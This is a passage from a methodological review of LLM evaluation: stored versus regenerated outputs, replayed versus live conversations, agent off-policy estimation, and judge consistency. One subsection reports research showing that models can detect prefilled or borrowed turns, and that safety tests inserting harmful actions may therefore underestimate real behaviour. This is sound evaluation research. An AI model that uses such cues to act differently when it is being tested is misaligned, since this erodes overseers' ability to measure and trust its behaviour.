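Stable averages can also hide changes on individual questions. Hua and colleagues had people mark the model's answers to 50 questions from each test under all 12 templates. On the graduate-level science test GPQA Diamond, only 52% of questions were answered correctly under every template or incorrectly under every template. Since the model always chose the most likely token, random sampling can't explain why results varied on the other 48%. A list of the GPQA questions that a model fails may therefore apply only to the template that produced it.

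A better scorer also can't repair answers spoiled by a bad prompt. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) found a cybersecurity test whose prompt template showed the required format with the letter X as a placeholder for the answer. Gemma-4 copied the X, and 473 of its 500 outputs contained text but no chosen option. It scored 4.0%, while the median for other models was 91.9%. No rule for reading the stored outputs could recover the missing choices, so Berriche and colleagues had to correct the prompt and generate new answers.

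### Do candidate scores match generated answers?

Researchers often score candidate answers to avoid interpreting free text. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) distinguishes three methods. In symbol scoring, the prompt lists all the options and researchers compare the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D. Hybrid scoring uses the same prompt but compares the probabilities of each option's full text. Cloze scoring presents each option without the others.

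Methods that compare full texts usually correct for length, because every extra token lowers the probability of the whole. For an option $y$ of $\ell$ tokens, *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) uses the average log probability per token:

$$\frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

This requires token probabilities, which the providers of closed models often withhold. The same study therefore scored open models on candidate answers and closed models on the answers they generated. Any difference between the two groups' scores mixes differences in ability and scoring method.

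Berriche and colleagues scored eight open models both ways on RedSage-Bench, a set of 30,000 cybersecurity questions, to measure how much the method can matter. The median difference was only 2.8 points, but the difference was large for two models.

| Model | Written answers | Candidate scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 45.7% | 86.6% |
| Qwen3.6 | 85.9% | 59.2% |
| Llama-3.3 | 85.1% | 84.8% |
| Foundation-Sec | 78.2% | 74.4% |

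Gemma-4 came seventh of the eight on written answers and first on candidate scores, while Qwen3.6 went from joint first to seventh. Gemma-4's low score for written answers may reflect trouble with the required format more than a lack of knowledge, but a user who needs that format would still get bad answers.

The gap can be even wider for facts that have changed. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) examined cases in which models ranked an outdated answer above a newer one, and added a date to the start of the prompt. In candidate scoring, the date moved the newer answer ahead in 61% to 81% of held-out cases across four models. When the models wrote freely, they gave the newer answer only 1% to 15% of the time. A model writing freely isn't limited to the two candidates, so it can rank the newer answer above the outdated one and still write something else.

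In *Positions Are Not Facts*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the most closely matched comparison, in which both measurements used the same history, question and access to earlier text. In one of their examples, a record gives a duration of 12 hours, and a later record changes it to 18, with an instruction to use the earlier unit. When the researchers blocked access to the first record and asked for the current duration, all eight models they tested preferred the new value over the old one more strongly. But six gave fewer complete answers, because they left out the unit, got it wrong or failed to stop writing.

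Across the six models, 198 answers were lost in this way. In all of them, candidate scoring still favoured the right answer over the old one. The score measures the gap between the two answers' probabilities, which can widen even when both fall, as long as the old answer's probability falls further. That happened on average in seven of the eight models.

A warning threshold based on the probability of the right answer caught 91% of the answers with a wrong or missing unit but only 1% of those that failed to stop. The candidate texts contained no end marker, so their probabilities carried no information about whether the model would stop after the answer. When Zhou and colleagues hid only the outdated number and left the unit visible, all eight models answered all 60 questions completely.

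Razeghi lists other behaviour that fixed candidates can't measure, such as how often a model asks a clarifying question or how it balances conflicting principles. They also can't measure anything that depends on the model's own earlier replies, a limit that matters most for stored conversations.

### What the stored text still supports

A mismatch doesn't affect claims about the stored text. Model A answered 370 of 500 items correctly under the original prompt, whatever prompt the company uses later. Researchers can count how many stored answers contain a refusal, check the answers against a corrected key, or change a judge's prompt and grade the same text again. Berriche and colleagues note that holding the outputs fixed isolates the effect of such a change exactly, whereas testing a change to the model's own prompt requires new outputs.

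Probabilities computed under a new prompt are valid measurements too, as long as the analyst states which prompt was used. An analyst can correctly report that A, given no instructions, assigns a low probability to an answer it wrote under detailed ones, but this doesn't show that the answer was improbable when A wrote it. Similarly, candidate scoring can show that a model ranks the right option above three others, which may be enough for a study of grammar or factual recall.

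The company that instructs A to answer in one sentence can therefore use the stored answers to describe how A behaves without that instruction, and to choose a scorer for its own test. To learn how often A's one-sentence answers are right, it has to generate new answers with the instruction.

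## Can a stored conversation stand in for a live one?

A stored conversation can replace a live one for testing how a model replies to a given history or for finding what caused a failure. It works poorly for measuring how well a model handles a whole conversation, because each reply affects what the user says next. The stored history contains events that the tested model might have prevented and lacks others that it would have caused.

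### Static and interactive evaluation

Suppose a customer tells a support service that an app won't open. Model A replies, "Which version do you have?", and the customer answers, "Version 3". Researchers store the conversation and replay the customer's messages to model B. B's first reply suggests reinstalling the app, but the next message it receives is still "Version 3". B's score now depends partly on how it responds to an answer to model A's question.

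Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey of research on multi-turn interaction, distinguish static dialogue evaluation from interactive tasks. In a static evaluation, the researchers fix the histories in advance, and the model's reply has no effect on later input. In an interactive task, the next message $q_{t+1}$ depends on the history $h_t$ and the model's reply $r_t$:

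$$q_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid h_t, r_t)$$

By this definition, a test can have many turns and still be static. MT-Bench is an early set of 80 two-turn dialogues, and the survey classifies most tests in its family as static.

If $\pi$ is the tested model, the probability of a whole conversation of $T$ turns is

$$p(q_1, r_1, \dots, q_T, r_T) = P(q_1)\,\pi(r_1 \mid h_1)\prod_{t=2}^{T} P(q_t \mid h_{t-1}, r_{t-1})\,\pi(r_t \mid h_t)$$

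When another model wrote the history, that model's probabilities replace $\pi$ in every turn but the last, so the evaluation is partly off-policy even if the tested model writes a new final reply.

The number of possible conversations multiplies with every turn, so a larger store doesn't solve this. *MultiTurnRoute* (2026) is a platform for testing routers, which are programs that choose which model answers each message. For its static track, nine models answered every turn of 3,996 recorded conversations, each time with the original history as context. A five-turn conversation therefore needs 45 stored answers. If each model's answer led to its own continuation, the same conversation would need 66,429 stored answers (9 + 81 + … + 9⁵). The platform also has an interactive track, in which a simulated user reads each reply and writes the next message.

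### How borrowed histories change verdicts

*TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models keep track of a user's requirements as a conversation develops, and compares stored and live conversations on the same cases. In one scenario, a bakery owner with two part-time employees and about $8,000 in monthly revenue describes a partnership with a coffee shop. Over several messages the partnership grows to include 6 a.m. deliveries, a staffed counter, catering and subscription boxes, and then the owner asks for a rollout plan. To pass, the model has to recognise that the bakery can't manage all this.

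The "live" user is a simulation. A language model interprets each reply from the model being tested, and fixed rules determine what the user does next, such as correcting that model or adding a requirement. A language model then writes the user's message. Another language model extracts evidence from the final reply, and fixed rules turn that evidence into a pass or a fail.

Chen and colleagues ran 200 matched cases in four ways:

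| Method | What the researchers fix | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Final turn only | The whole history before the last reply | 32.5% |
| Replay | The user's messages, but not the model's replies | 35.0% |
| Live | The scenario only | 36.5% |
| Scripted disclosure | Templates that present the user's information | 43.5% |

Live conversation produced only three more passes than replay and eight more than the final-turn method. Scripted disclosure produced 14 more than live conversation. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the templates, which never omit or reword a fact and so make the requirements easier to see. Judging by the averages, replay looks like a good substitute for a live user that takes fewer resources.

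Individual verdicts changed far more. Chen and colleagues picked scenarios that one model had passed live and another had failed, then reran the second model with either the user's messages alone or the whole history from the first model's conversation. As a control, they also reran models with material from those models' own conversations.

| Borrowed material | Failures that became passes | Passes that became failures | Verdicts that changed in the control |
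|---|---|---|---|
| User's messages | 45.8% | 54.2% | 3.6% |
| Whole history | 62.5% | 60.4% | 0.0% |

The second model's verdict often changed, in both directions, to match the verdict of the model whose conversation it borrowed. Such changes can cancel out in an average. Suppose B fails 50 cases that A passes and passes 50 that A fails. At the rates for borrowed user messages, about 23 of B's failures would become passes and about 27 of its passes would become failures. B would have only about four fewer passes in total, even though about 50 of its verdicts had changed.

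These rates apply to pairs that the researchers selected because the two models disagreed, so they don't show how often borrowing would change a verdict across all cases. Selection can also exaggerate the effect, because a model that failed once through bad luck may pass on a second attempt. The low control rates suggest that luck is not the main explanation, though a new live conversation could vary more than a reused one. The experiment used earlier scenarios and models than TurnFlow's current ranking does.

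Borrowing a conversation history makes one model's results more like another's, so giving A's history to every model in a comparison can hide real differences between them.

Whether a model succeeds can depend a lot on the course of the conversation. In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues took 320 cases that models had consistently failed and put all the user's information into a single prompt. The models then passed half of them. They passed 81% of the cases that involved keeping track of changing constraints, but only one of the 64 in which a user had started carrying out a plan without settling whether it made sense.

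### When a stored history is enough

Replay loses little when the tested model has little influence on what happens next. *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026) tested language models as interpreters between two speakers of different languages. It compared scripted conversations with live ones between simulated speakers, using two interpreter models and six language pairs. Live scores were significantly higher in four of the 12 comparisons, and the other eight showed no significant difference. The study concludes that replay recovers most of what live simulation measures with a fraction of the resources.

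This is probably because the speakers have their own aims, which an adequate translation doesn't change. Both interpreters scored above 90% in the scripted conversations. A poor interpreter would cause misunderstandings that the speakers would then try to repair, and a script written in advance can't include those repairs. Each comparison also had fewer than 90 live conversations, so it could have missed modest differences.

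A stored history also works when the goal is to measure the next reply itself. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) takes the beginnings of real conversations with earlier models, removes identifying details and has a new model write the next reply. Developers can use the rate of bad replies to forecast what users will encounter after release, then check the forecast once the model is in use. The forecast describes how the new model continues conversations that earlier models helped to shape. If the new model leads users into different conversations, the check after release may reveal the resulting error.

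### Using replay to find a cause

A stored conversation suits some causal questions better than a live one. Models often do worse when a user reveals a task over several messages instead of all at once. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, asked whether the model's own earlier replies contribute to this. With a live user, changing those replies would also change the user's later messages, making it hard to tell the two effects apart. Replaying the same user messages isolates the effect of the model's replies.

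The study tested five models on 627 tasks of six kinds, including mathematics, programming and database queries. Average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.137 to 0.224 lower when the user revealed the task in pieces. The researchers then replaced every earlier model reply in the finished conversations with "Acknowledged" and had the same model write the final answer again. Over 2,973 conversations, the average score rose by 0.027 (95% confidence interval 0.013 to 0.041).

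Replacing the replies also shortened the history, which might have helped by itself. To test this, the researchers repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement was as long as the original reply. On the 264 conversations in this comparison, the gain was 0.068 with the long replacements and 0.069 with the short ones, so the shorter history does not explain the improvement.

The average gain is small because large effects in opposite directions partly cancel out. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that required calling software functions and fell by 0.133 on programming, where an earlier reply may contain code worth keeping. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, 303 of 595 failures became successes and 195 of 1,329 successes became failures. Some of these changes are probably ordinary variation between runs.

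The same caution applies to the study's search for individual harmful replies. The researchers selected 237 conversations with a clear drop in performance, then replaced one earlier reply at a time and let the model rewrite everything after it. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the result. But each conversation had about six replacements, and a rerun can change the result even without an edit. If each rerun had a 10% chance of improving the result, six reruns would produce at least one improvement 47% of the time.

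A repeat test shows that this concern is realistic. The researchers took the replacement with the largest effect from each of 60 conversations and ran it twice more at temperature zero. Only 43 of the 60 replacements had the same kind of effect (better, worse or unchanged) in all three runs. The 63.7% figure therefore probably overstates how often one particular reply was to blame.

Li and colleagues point out that their results hold for the recorded user messages and do not account for any later change in the user's behaviour. The results show how a model's words affect its own later answers, but not how well a real conversation would go if the model said less.

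*Hx2Dx* (2026) used replay to separate two skills in medical diagnosis. Seven models worked on 1,000 published cases under three conditions. In the first, they received each full case. In the second, they had to question a simulated patient and order tests themselves. In the third, every model received the questions, answers and test results, but not the diagnosis, from the live conversations of GLM 5.3 Flash, the most accurate model in the second condition. The table shows five of the models and counts partly correct diagnoses as correct.

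| Model | Full case | Own live questioning | GLM's conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 83.9% | 47.4% | 56.3% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 79.7% | 54.4% | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.1% | 50.3% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 74.7% | 38.5% | 52.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.9% | 23.6% | 48.0% |

GPT-6-Luna ranked first on full cases but third when it had to gather the evidence itself. With GLM's conversations it did about as well as GLM, which suggests that its weakness was in questioning rather than diagnosis. Using the same conversations doubled Llama 4 Scout's accuracy and shrank the gap between the best and worst of the seven models from 32.5 points to 11.4. Scores from GLM's conversations are therefore useful for comparing how well models diagnose from the same evidence, but they would badly understate the differences that patients would encounter.

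### Adding a few simulated turns

An evaluator can also start from a stored history and continue with a simulated user. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, tested whether this helps predict the results of randomised experiments on an AI assistant at Meta. They scored each version's replies with a classifier trained to predict whether a user would return within six hours. They then compared the predicted effects with the measured effects on user engagement using F1, which combines the share of predicted effects that were real with the share of real effects that were predicted.

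Scoring only the next reply in 1,000 stored conversations gave an F1 of 68.2%. F1 rose to 79.4% with one simulated turn and 81.9% with three, then fell to 76.2% with eight. Extra turns also seemed a better use of money than extra conversations. Continuing 250 conversations for three turns gave 79.8%, compared with 68.2% for 1,000 conversations without continuation, with the same number of scored replies.

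The researchers chose the best number of turns using the same 130 comparisons that produced these scores, which biases the scores in that number's favour. On a broader set of 218 comparisons, three simulated turns raised F1 by 6.6 points, with an uncertainty range from a loss of 6.7 points to a gain of 23.7, so the benefit is plausible but not established.

Static scoring can also predict live results after researchers calibrate it against past experiments. In a separate test on 113 later comparisons, a calibrated score based on single replies reached an F1 of 81.1% and never predicted an effect in the wrong direction. The uncalibrated classifier reached 34.3% and got the direction wrong 31 times. Much of the correction came from knowing whether the new model belonged to a higher or lower capability tier than the old one, not from the stored conversations.

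Simulated users can differ from real ones even in how much they write. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), a study of customer-service agents, found that users wrote at most 50 words in total in 89.0% of real conversations but only 22.4% of simulated ones. Such differences could build up over a long simulation, which would fit the lower score at eight turns. A score obtained with a simulated user is therefore also an estimate of live performance and needs checking against real conversations.

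### Models that recognise borrowed turns

Evaluators sometimes prefill a conversation, inserting text as if the model had written it, to create a situation the model would rarely reach by itself. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) studied whether models can tell this text from their own. They measured detection (whether a model says, when asked, that it did not write the text) and resistance (whether its answer moves away from the position in the text).

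One experiment used harmless preferences, such as whether a model prefers independent or blockbuster video games. The researchers kept only questions that a model answered the same way across seven wordings, then inserted text that argued for the other option. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on where they appeared, and never flagged text it had written itself. With a more explicit prompt, it detected up to 95% of insertions in its reasoning.

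When text was inserted into its reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 resisted by moving away from the inserted position in 49% of cases, but in about half of those it still identified the text as its own. Resistance therefore doesn't prove that a model detected the insertion, because a model with a stable preference may return to it regardless of who wrote the earlier text. Across models and conditions, the correlation between detection and resistance was only 0.08.

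In another experiment, researchers took existing conversations and either kept an assistant turn or replaced it with one from another source. Claude Opus 4.6 was best at telling them apart. It rated a replaced turn as more suspicious than an original one about 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But when the researchers simply asked models to continue the conversation, the models almost never mentioned the replacement, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did.

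Formatting can also reveal that a transcript came from another model. When the evaluation framework Inspect reloaded some stored messages from GPT-5.2, it added hidden tags to them. Claude Opus 4.5 cited these tags as a reason to think the messages were not its own, and removing them changed how often models denied authorship. So a cached transcript can differ from a live one even when every visible word is the same.

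These results matter most for safety tests that insert harmful actions into a model's history and measure whether it continues them. In one such test, Claude Opus 4.5 denied having written 88% of the transcripts when asked. The researchers had no examples of harmful actions the model had taken itself, so they could not tell how many denials were reactions to the harmful content. But if a model stops because it doesn't regard the earlier actions as its own, the test underestimates how often it would continue harmful actions it had started itself.

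A model's failure to mention a borrowed turn is not evidence that it failed to detect the turn. Wang and colleagues recommend that evaluators measure detection and resistance separately and make inserted text more realistic. Where possible, evaluators can also run the same test on transcripts the model wrote itself. Without that comparison, the result shows how the model continues a supplied history, which may differ from how it behaves after its own actions.

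### Estimating an agent's performance from logs

The same problem arises when an agent interacts with tools and websites instead of users. A company may have thousands of logged runs from an old agent and want to know how a new one would perform without running it on a real system. Importance weighting breaks down on long runs for the same reason as on long answers. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which the probability of a run under the new agent differed from that under the old one by factors of up to about $10^{15}$.

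ADWM instead learns to imitate the environment. It trains on the logs to predict a compressed numerical representation of what an agent will see after each action. The new agent then chooses an action, ADWM generates the next observation, and the two alternate until the simulated run ends. ADWM also predicts the reward at each step, and the average total reward over many simulated runs is the estimate of the agent's performance.

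Liu and colleagues tested ADWM on a shopping website, two text-based simulations and a question-answering task. In each of six comparisons, they ranked agents by estimated performance and by performance in the real environment. ADWM's rank correlation averaged 0.82, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Ordinary importance weighting averaged −0.61, so it tended to rank better agents lower.

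The 0.82 is weaker evidence than it looks. Five of the six comparisons included only five agents, all versions of one agent that took a random action 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the time. These are easier to rank than five competing products. With five agents, a correlation of 0.9 means one neighbouring pair was swapped, and a random ranking would do at least that well about 4% of the time. In the weakest comparison, the correlation was 0.67, with a confidence interval from −0.91 to 1.00.

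A simulator can rank agents correctly and still misestimate their success rates. If ADWM estimated success rates of 80%, 70% and 60% for agents that really achieve 40%, 30% and 20%, its rank correlation would be perfect. Errors can also build up over a run. If errors were independent, a simulator that got each step right 95% of the time would get all 20 steps of a run right only 36% of the time. And the logs may contain no examples of what happens after an action that only the new agent would take.

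ADWM needs access to the new agent's internal workings because it passes observations to the agent as numbers and uses the agent's action probabilities to steer the simulation. That rules out most commercial models. An exact correction would also use the old agent's probabilities, but ADWM leaves them out because they are often unknown. Leaving them out keeps the simulated runs close to the logged ones, but the runs then follow the new agent's behaviour less exactly.

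Other simulators use a language model to write the environment's responses. *C-World* (2026), which simulates software tools, reports a rank correlation of 0.883 with real execution. *EnvSimBench* (2026) measures how accurately language models predict the result of an action when given the environment's current state and the code behind the action. It warns that success under these conditions doesn't automatically carry over to environments with unstated rules, such as many real websites and workplaces.

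Learned environments are therefore more useful for choosing which agents to test than for reporting how well they perform. Liu and colleagues suggest ranking the candidates offline, then doing a small number of live runs with the highest-ranked agents and those that are hardest to tell apart.

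## What can be learned by rescoring the same outputs?

Rescoring the same outputs shows how much a result depends on the scorer. The text stays fixed, so any change in the score must come from the judge, its instructions or the rule used to extract the answers. Such changes can be larger than the gaps between the models being compared. But a scorer that gives the same scores every time can still be wrong, and rescoring can't show what the model would have written on another run.

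### Changing only the scorer

Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be two scorers and $y_i$ the stored answer to item $i$. The effect of switching from the first scorer to the second is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[s_2(x_i,y_i)-s_1(x_i,y_i)\big]$$

Suppose a corrected answer key changes ten of model A's answers from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. A's score rises by 1.2 points, entirely because of the new key.

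Researchers can rescore the same outputs by running the same judge again, using another judge, rewording the judge's instructions or changing the program that extracts the final answer. Every rerun on LiveMCPBench combined new agent behaviour with newly written grading criteria. Grading one stored run 23 times would have isolated the effect of the grading.

Rescoring also helps when a team has changed both the prompt and the scorer. Berriche and colleagues score the original outputs under the original rule and under a new one, then score regenerated outputs under that same new rule and finally with a judge. If $S_{\text{outputs, scorer}}$ is the score for each combination, the total change splits into three parts:

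$$S_{\text{new, judge}} - S_{\text{old, old}} = \underbrace{(S_{\text{old, rule}} - S_{\text{old, old}})}_{\text{new rule}} + \underbrace{(S_{\text{new, rule}} - S_{\text{old, rule}})}_{\text{new outputs}} + \underbrace{(S_{\text{new, judge}} - S_{\text{new, rule}})}_{\text{judge instead of rule}}$$

The first part compares two scorers on the old outputs, and the last compares two scorers on the new ones. Only the middle part measures the effect of generating the answers differently.

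### Extracting the answer

Even a test with a simple answer key needs a program to find the answer in the model's output. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) stored Qwen3-8B's outputs for 1,319 school mathematics problems and applied three extraction rules to the same outputs.

| Extraction rule | Marked right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Last number in the answer | 1,192 | 90.37% |
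| Number after the marker "####" | 1,159 | 87.87% |
| Number after a phrase such as "answer is" or an equals sign, otherwise the last number | 720 | 54.59% |

The marker rule missed some answers because the model kept writing after the marker or gave its final value later. The third rule often picked up a number from the middle of the working. The last-number rule scored highest, but that doesn't prove it is the best rule. For example, it extracts 2 from an answer that ends "She has 18 eggs, which is 2 more than before". Verma recommends checking any rule against a hand-labelled sample that includes units, intermediate numbers and malformed answers.

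Extraction errors also affect some models more than others. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared pattern-matching rules with reference labels for 36 models and found that the rules lowered many scores substantially and changed the ranking. It separates cases where the rules find no answer from those where they find one but fail to match it to the key. Gemma-3 models often followed the requested format but still lost marks because their answers were too wordy to match.

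Some comparisons of extraction methods change the text being scored. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) compared five methods on five reasoning models. One method adds a formatting instruction to the prompt, so the model has to generate new answers, and the method's score also reflects how the model responds to the instruction.

When the target is less clear than a number, scorers may differ because they define it differently. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) used three classifiers to judge whether 10,276 stored reasoning texts acknowledged a hint that had influenced the model's answer. The acknowledgement rates were 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7%. With that many texts, the usual standard error is only about 0.4 points, so collecting more would not close the gaps. The paper attributes the differences to how strictly each classifier defines acknowledgement. A definition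 that only requires mentioning the hint is easier to meet than one that requires presenting it as a reason for the answer.

### Running the same judge again

A judge model draws its verdict at random in the same way that a tested model draws its answer. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, had three open models grade the same texts three times with identical prompts and settings. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

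$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{chance}}}$$

Here $D_{\text{observed}}$ is the disagreement between the runs and $D_{\text{chance}}$ is the disagreement expected if the same verdicts were assigned to items at random. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and researchers commonly ask for at least 0.8.

On SummaC, where the judge decides whether a summary is consistent with its source, alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a DeepSeek-R1 model and 0.79 for Qwen 3. On MT-Bench, where the judge picks the better of two conversations or declares a tie, alpha was 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56 for the same three models. Even Qwen 3 gave the same MT-Bench verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time.

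Averages varied less between runs than single verdicts did. On SummaC, accuracy against human labels had a standard deviation between runs of 2.1 points for Llama and 0.3 for Qwen. Taking the majority of three verdicts raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points. Haldar and Hockenmaier also report that turning off sampling made the judges 0.2 to 0.7 points less accurate, a drop no larger than one standard deviation between ordinary runs.

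Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare the same two responses 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict for the same question. Most questions were more stable than this, with medians of 4% and 6% for the two judges, but each judge exceeded 20% on eight questions.

Two verdicts on the same question differ from each other more often than either differs from the majority verdict. If 20% of verdicts on a question go against the majority and there are no ties, two new verdicts will differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). These differences partly cancel when verdicts are totaled across questions. If an average of 13.6% of verdicts go against the majority, the judge's randomness would give the share of wins over 100 questions a standard deviation of at most 3.4 percentage points.

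This was a hard test for the judges because the paired responses were close in quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Yagubyan also shuffled which response came first, so some of the changes may reflect a preference for one position rather than chance. At temperature zero, the rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. At the default temperature, a single verdict matched the majority of all 50 verdicts about 87% of the time, and reaching 95% took 11 verdicts.

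More recent judges have been more consistent when rescoring the same outputs, though on different tasks. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), a judge checked three times whether a response met each criterion on a list, and any two verdicts on the same criterion agreed about 95% of the time. Some of that agreement is due to chance, because most verdicts were "present". *CESBench* (2026), a test of cryptographic engineering, rescored 100 stored responses with the same judge. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores are identical, was 0.99 for one type of task and 0.97 for the other.

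### Using a different judge

Scores usually vary more between judges than between repeated gradings by the same judge. In *MÖVE*, a German benchmark for public administration, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o Mini grade 200 stored samples ten times. They also had GPT-4o Mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral-Large-3 each grade 200 samples once. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation of scores for the same sample was 0.043 to 0.054 when one judge repeated the grading and 0.100 to 0.221 between judges, depending on the quality being graded.

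Dalerci and colleagues describe the variance between judges as two to four times that within one judge, but their ratio compares standard deviations. The variance between judges is about 5 to 17 times as large. The judge they ran repeatedly was set to temperature zero with a fixed seed, which would have kept its own variation low.

The judges also applied different standards when grading whether an answer was faithful to its source. GPT-4o Mini gave 90% of samples the lowest score. It rejected answers unless the source stated the link explicitly, while Llama accepted reasonable inferences. Rescaling the scores would not remove the disagreement, because the judges also ranked the samples differently.

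Instructions can matter as much as the choice of judge. In *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (2026), switching from one scoring protocol to another lowered four judges' average scores by 22 to 46 points out of 100. When Yagubyan reworded the judging prompt without changing its meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Each majority came from only 20 verdicts, so some close cases might have changed even with the same prompt.

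Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, compared the effect of the judge with the effect of generating a new answer. Five models each answered the 80 MT-Bench questions ten times, and all five graded every answer from 1 to 10. The study splits each model's scores into variation between items ($\sigma_\alpha^2$), between answers to one item ($\sigma_\beta^2$), between judges ($\sigma_\gamma^2$) and a remainder ($\sigma_\varepsilon^2$). With one answer per item and one judge picked at random from the panel, the variance of a model's average score is

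$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{X}) = \frac{\sigma_\alpha^2+\sigma_\beta^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{n} + \sigma_\gamma^2$$

The last term is a shared error of the kind described in the section on estimands, so adding items doesn't reduce it. For GPT-5.2, the first term is 0.016 and the second is 0.339. The choice of judge changes the model's average score by about 0.6 points, while drawing new answers to all 80 questions changes it by about 0.03. For every model, the judge accounted for more than 94% of the variance in the average score.

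That percentage applies to a single model's score, but much of the judge's effect cancels when two models are compared. The table shows each judge's scores for three of the models.

| Judge | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemini's lead over GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 8.02 | 7.91 | 8.02 | 0.11 |
| Llama | 8.98 | 8.81 | 8.39 | 0.17 |
| GPT | 8.20 | 8.67 | 6.09 | −0.47 |
| Gemini | 9.88 | 9.71 | 7.16 | 0.17 |
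| Claude | 8.68 | 8.49 | 5.99 | 0.19 |

The standard deviation across judges is 0.66 points for Gemini's score but only 0.25 for its lead over GPT. That variation still matters, because four judges scored Gemini slightly higher than GPT, while GPT scored itself clearly higher. Qwen tied for first place when it was the judge but came last under every other judge. This could be favouritism, though Qwen gave all five models nearly the same score. Dalerci and colleagues found no significant evidence that judges favoured their own outputs.

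CyclicJudge assigns items to judges in rotation. Each judge scores an equal share, so individual leniency or severity averages out across the panel with only one judgment per item. With five judgments per item, a single judge picked at random disagreed with the full panel about the best model in 51% of trials, compared with 20% for the rotation. When two models are compared on a fixed cache, both answers to an item should go to the same judge, so that the judge's leniency or severity also cancels in the paired comparison.

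Sometimes a second judge gives different scores that support the same conclusion. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), a study of image generation, rescored all 3,110 stored images with a judge from another model family. The average score rose from 1.15 to 1.45 and the differences between conditions shrank by about a sixth, but the ranking of the conditions stayed the same.

### Consistent but wrong

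A judge's score for an answer is the correct score plus an error that is fixed for that answer and an error that varies randomly each time the judge scores it. Averaging repeated scores reduces only the random error. At temperature zero, on software that does its arithmetic in a fixed order, a judge would give the same verdict every time, even if that verdict were wrong.

In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models score 300 stored responses three times each on a scale from 0 to 100. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the responses, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. Yet their scores had correlations of only 0.275 and 0.340 with the average of nine human raters, who agreed closely with one another. LLaMA's scores were also 23 points too high on average. The correlations may not carry over to current systems, because both judges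 are small and all the responses came from GPT-2, a very weak model.

The gap was narrower in *CESBench*. The judge agreed with its own earlier scores at 0.99 and 0.97, and with a human rater at 0.87 and 0.78 on a somewhat different sample of responses. The first two figures alone would have made the judge seem more accurate than the human comparison suggests.

Statistics designed for human examinations can encourage the same mistake. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, examines KR-20, which indicates how consistently the parts of a test rank the people who take it. For a checklist of $K$ elements, it is

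$$\text{KR-20} = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1-\frac{\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}{s^2}\right)$$

where $p_j$ is the share of answers credited with element $j$ and $s^2$ is the variance of the total scores. Nothing in the formula refers to the correct marks, and no term belongs to the judge.

Zhu tested this with short science answers assembled from known statements, so the correct marks were certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked each answer against ten elements. On the 180 answers with usable verdicts, KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's marks and 0.5231 for the correct ones. But the judge marked 10.4% of the missing elements as present. In an answer about refrigerators, for example, it credited a statement about an expansion valve although the answer never mentioned a valve.

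The values were nearly identical partly by coincidence, because the judge's errors clustered in a way that raised the coefficient. In simulations that held the judge's error rate at 4.72%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers varied in quality. A low value can therefore mean that the answers are similar in quality rather than that the judge is poor.

Zhu concludes that a claim about the judge itself needs either correct labels or deliberate changes to the judge's instructions. Labels also show where the errors are. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors, so a team could start by rewriting those five.

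Agreement between several judges is better evidence than one judge's repetition, but judges can make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many independent judges a panel of $k$ is worth when the average correlation between their errors is $\bar\rho$:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\rho}$$

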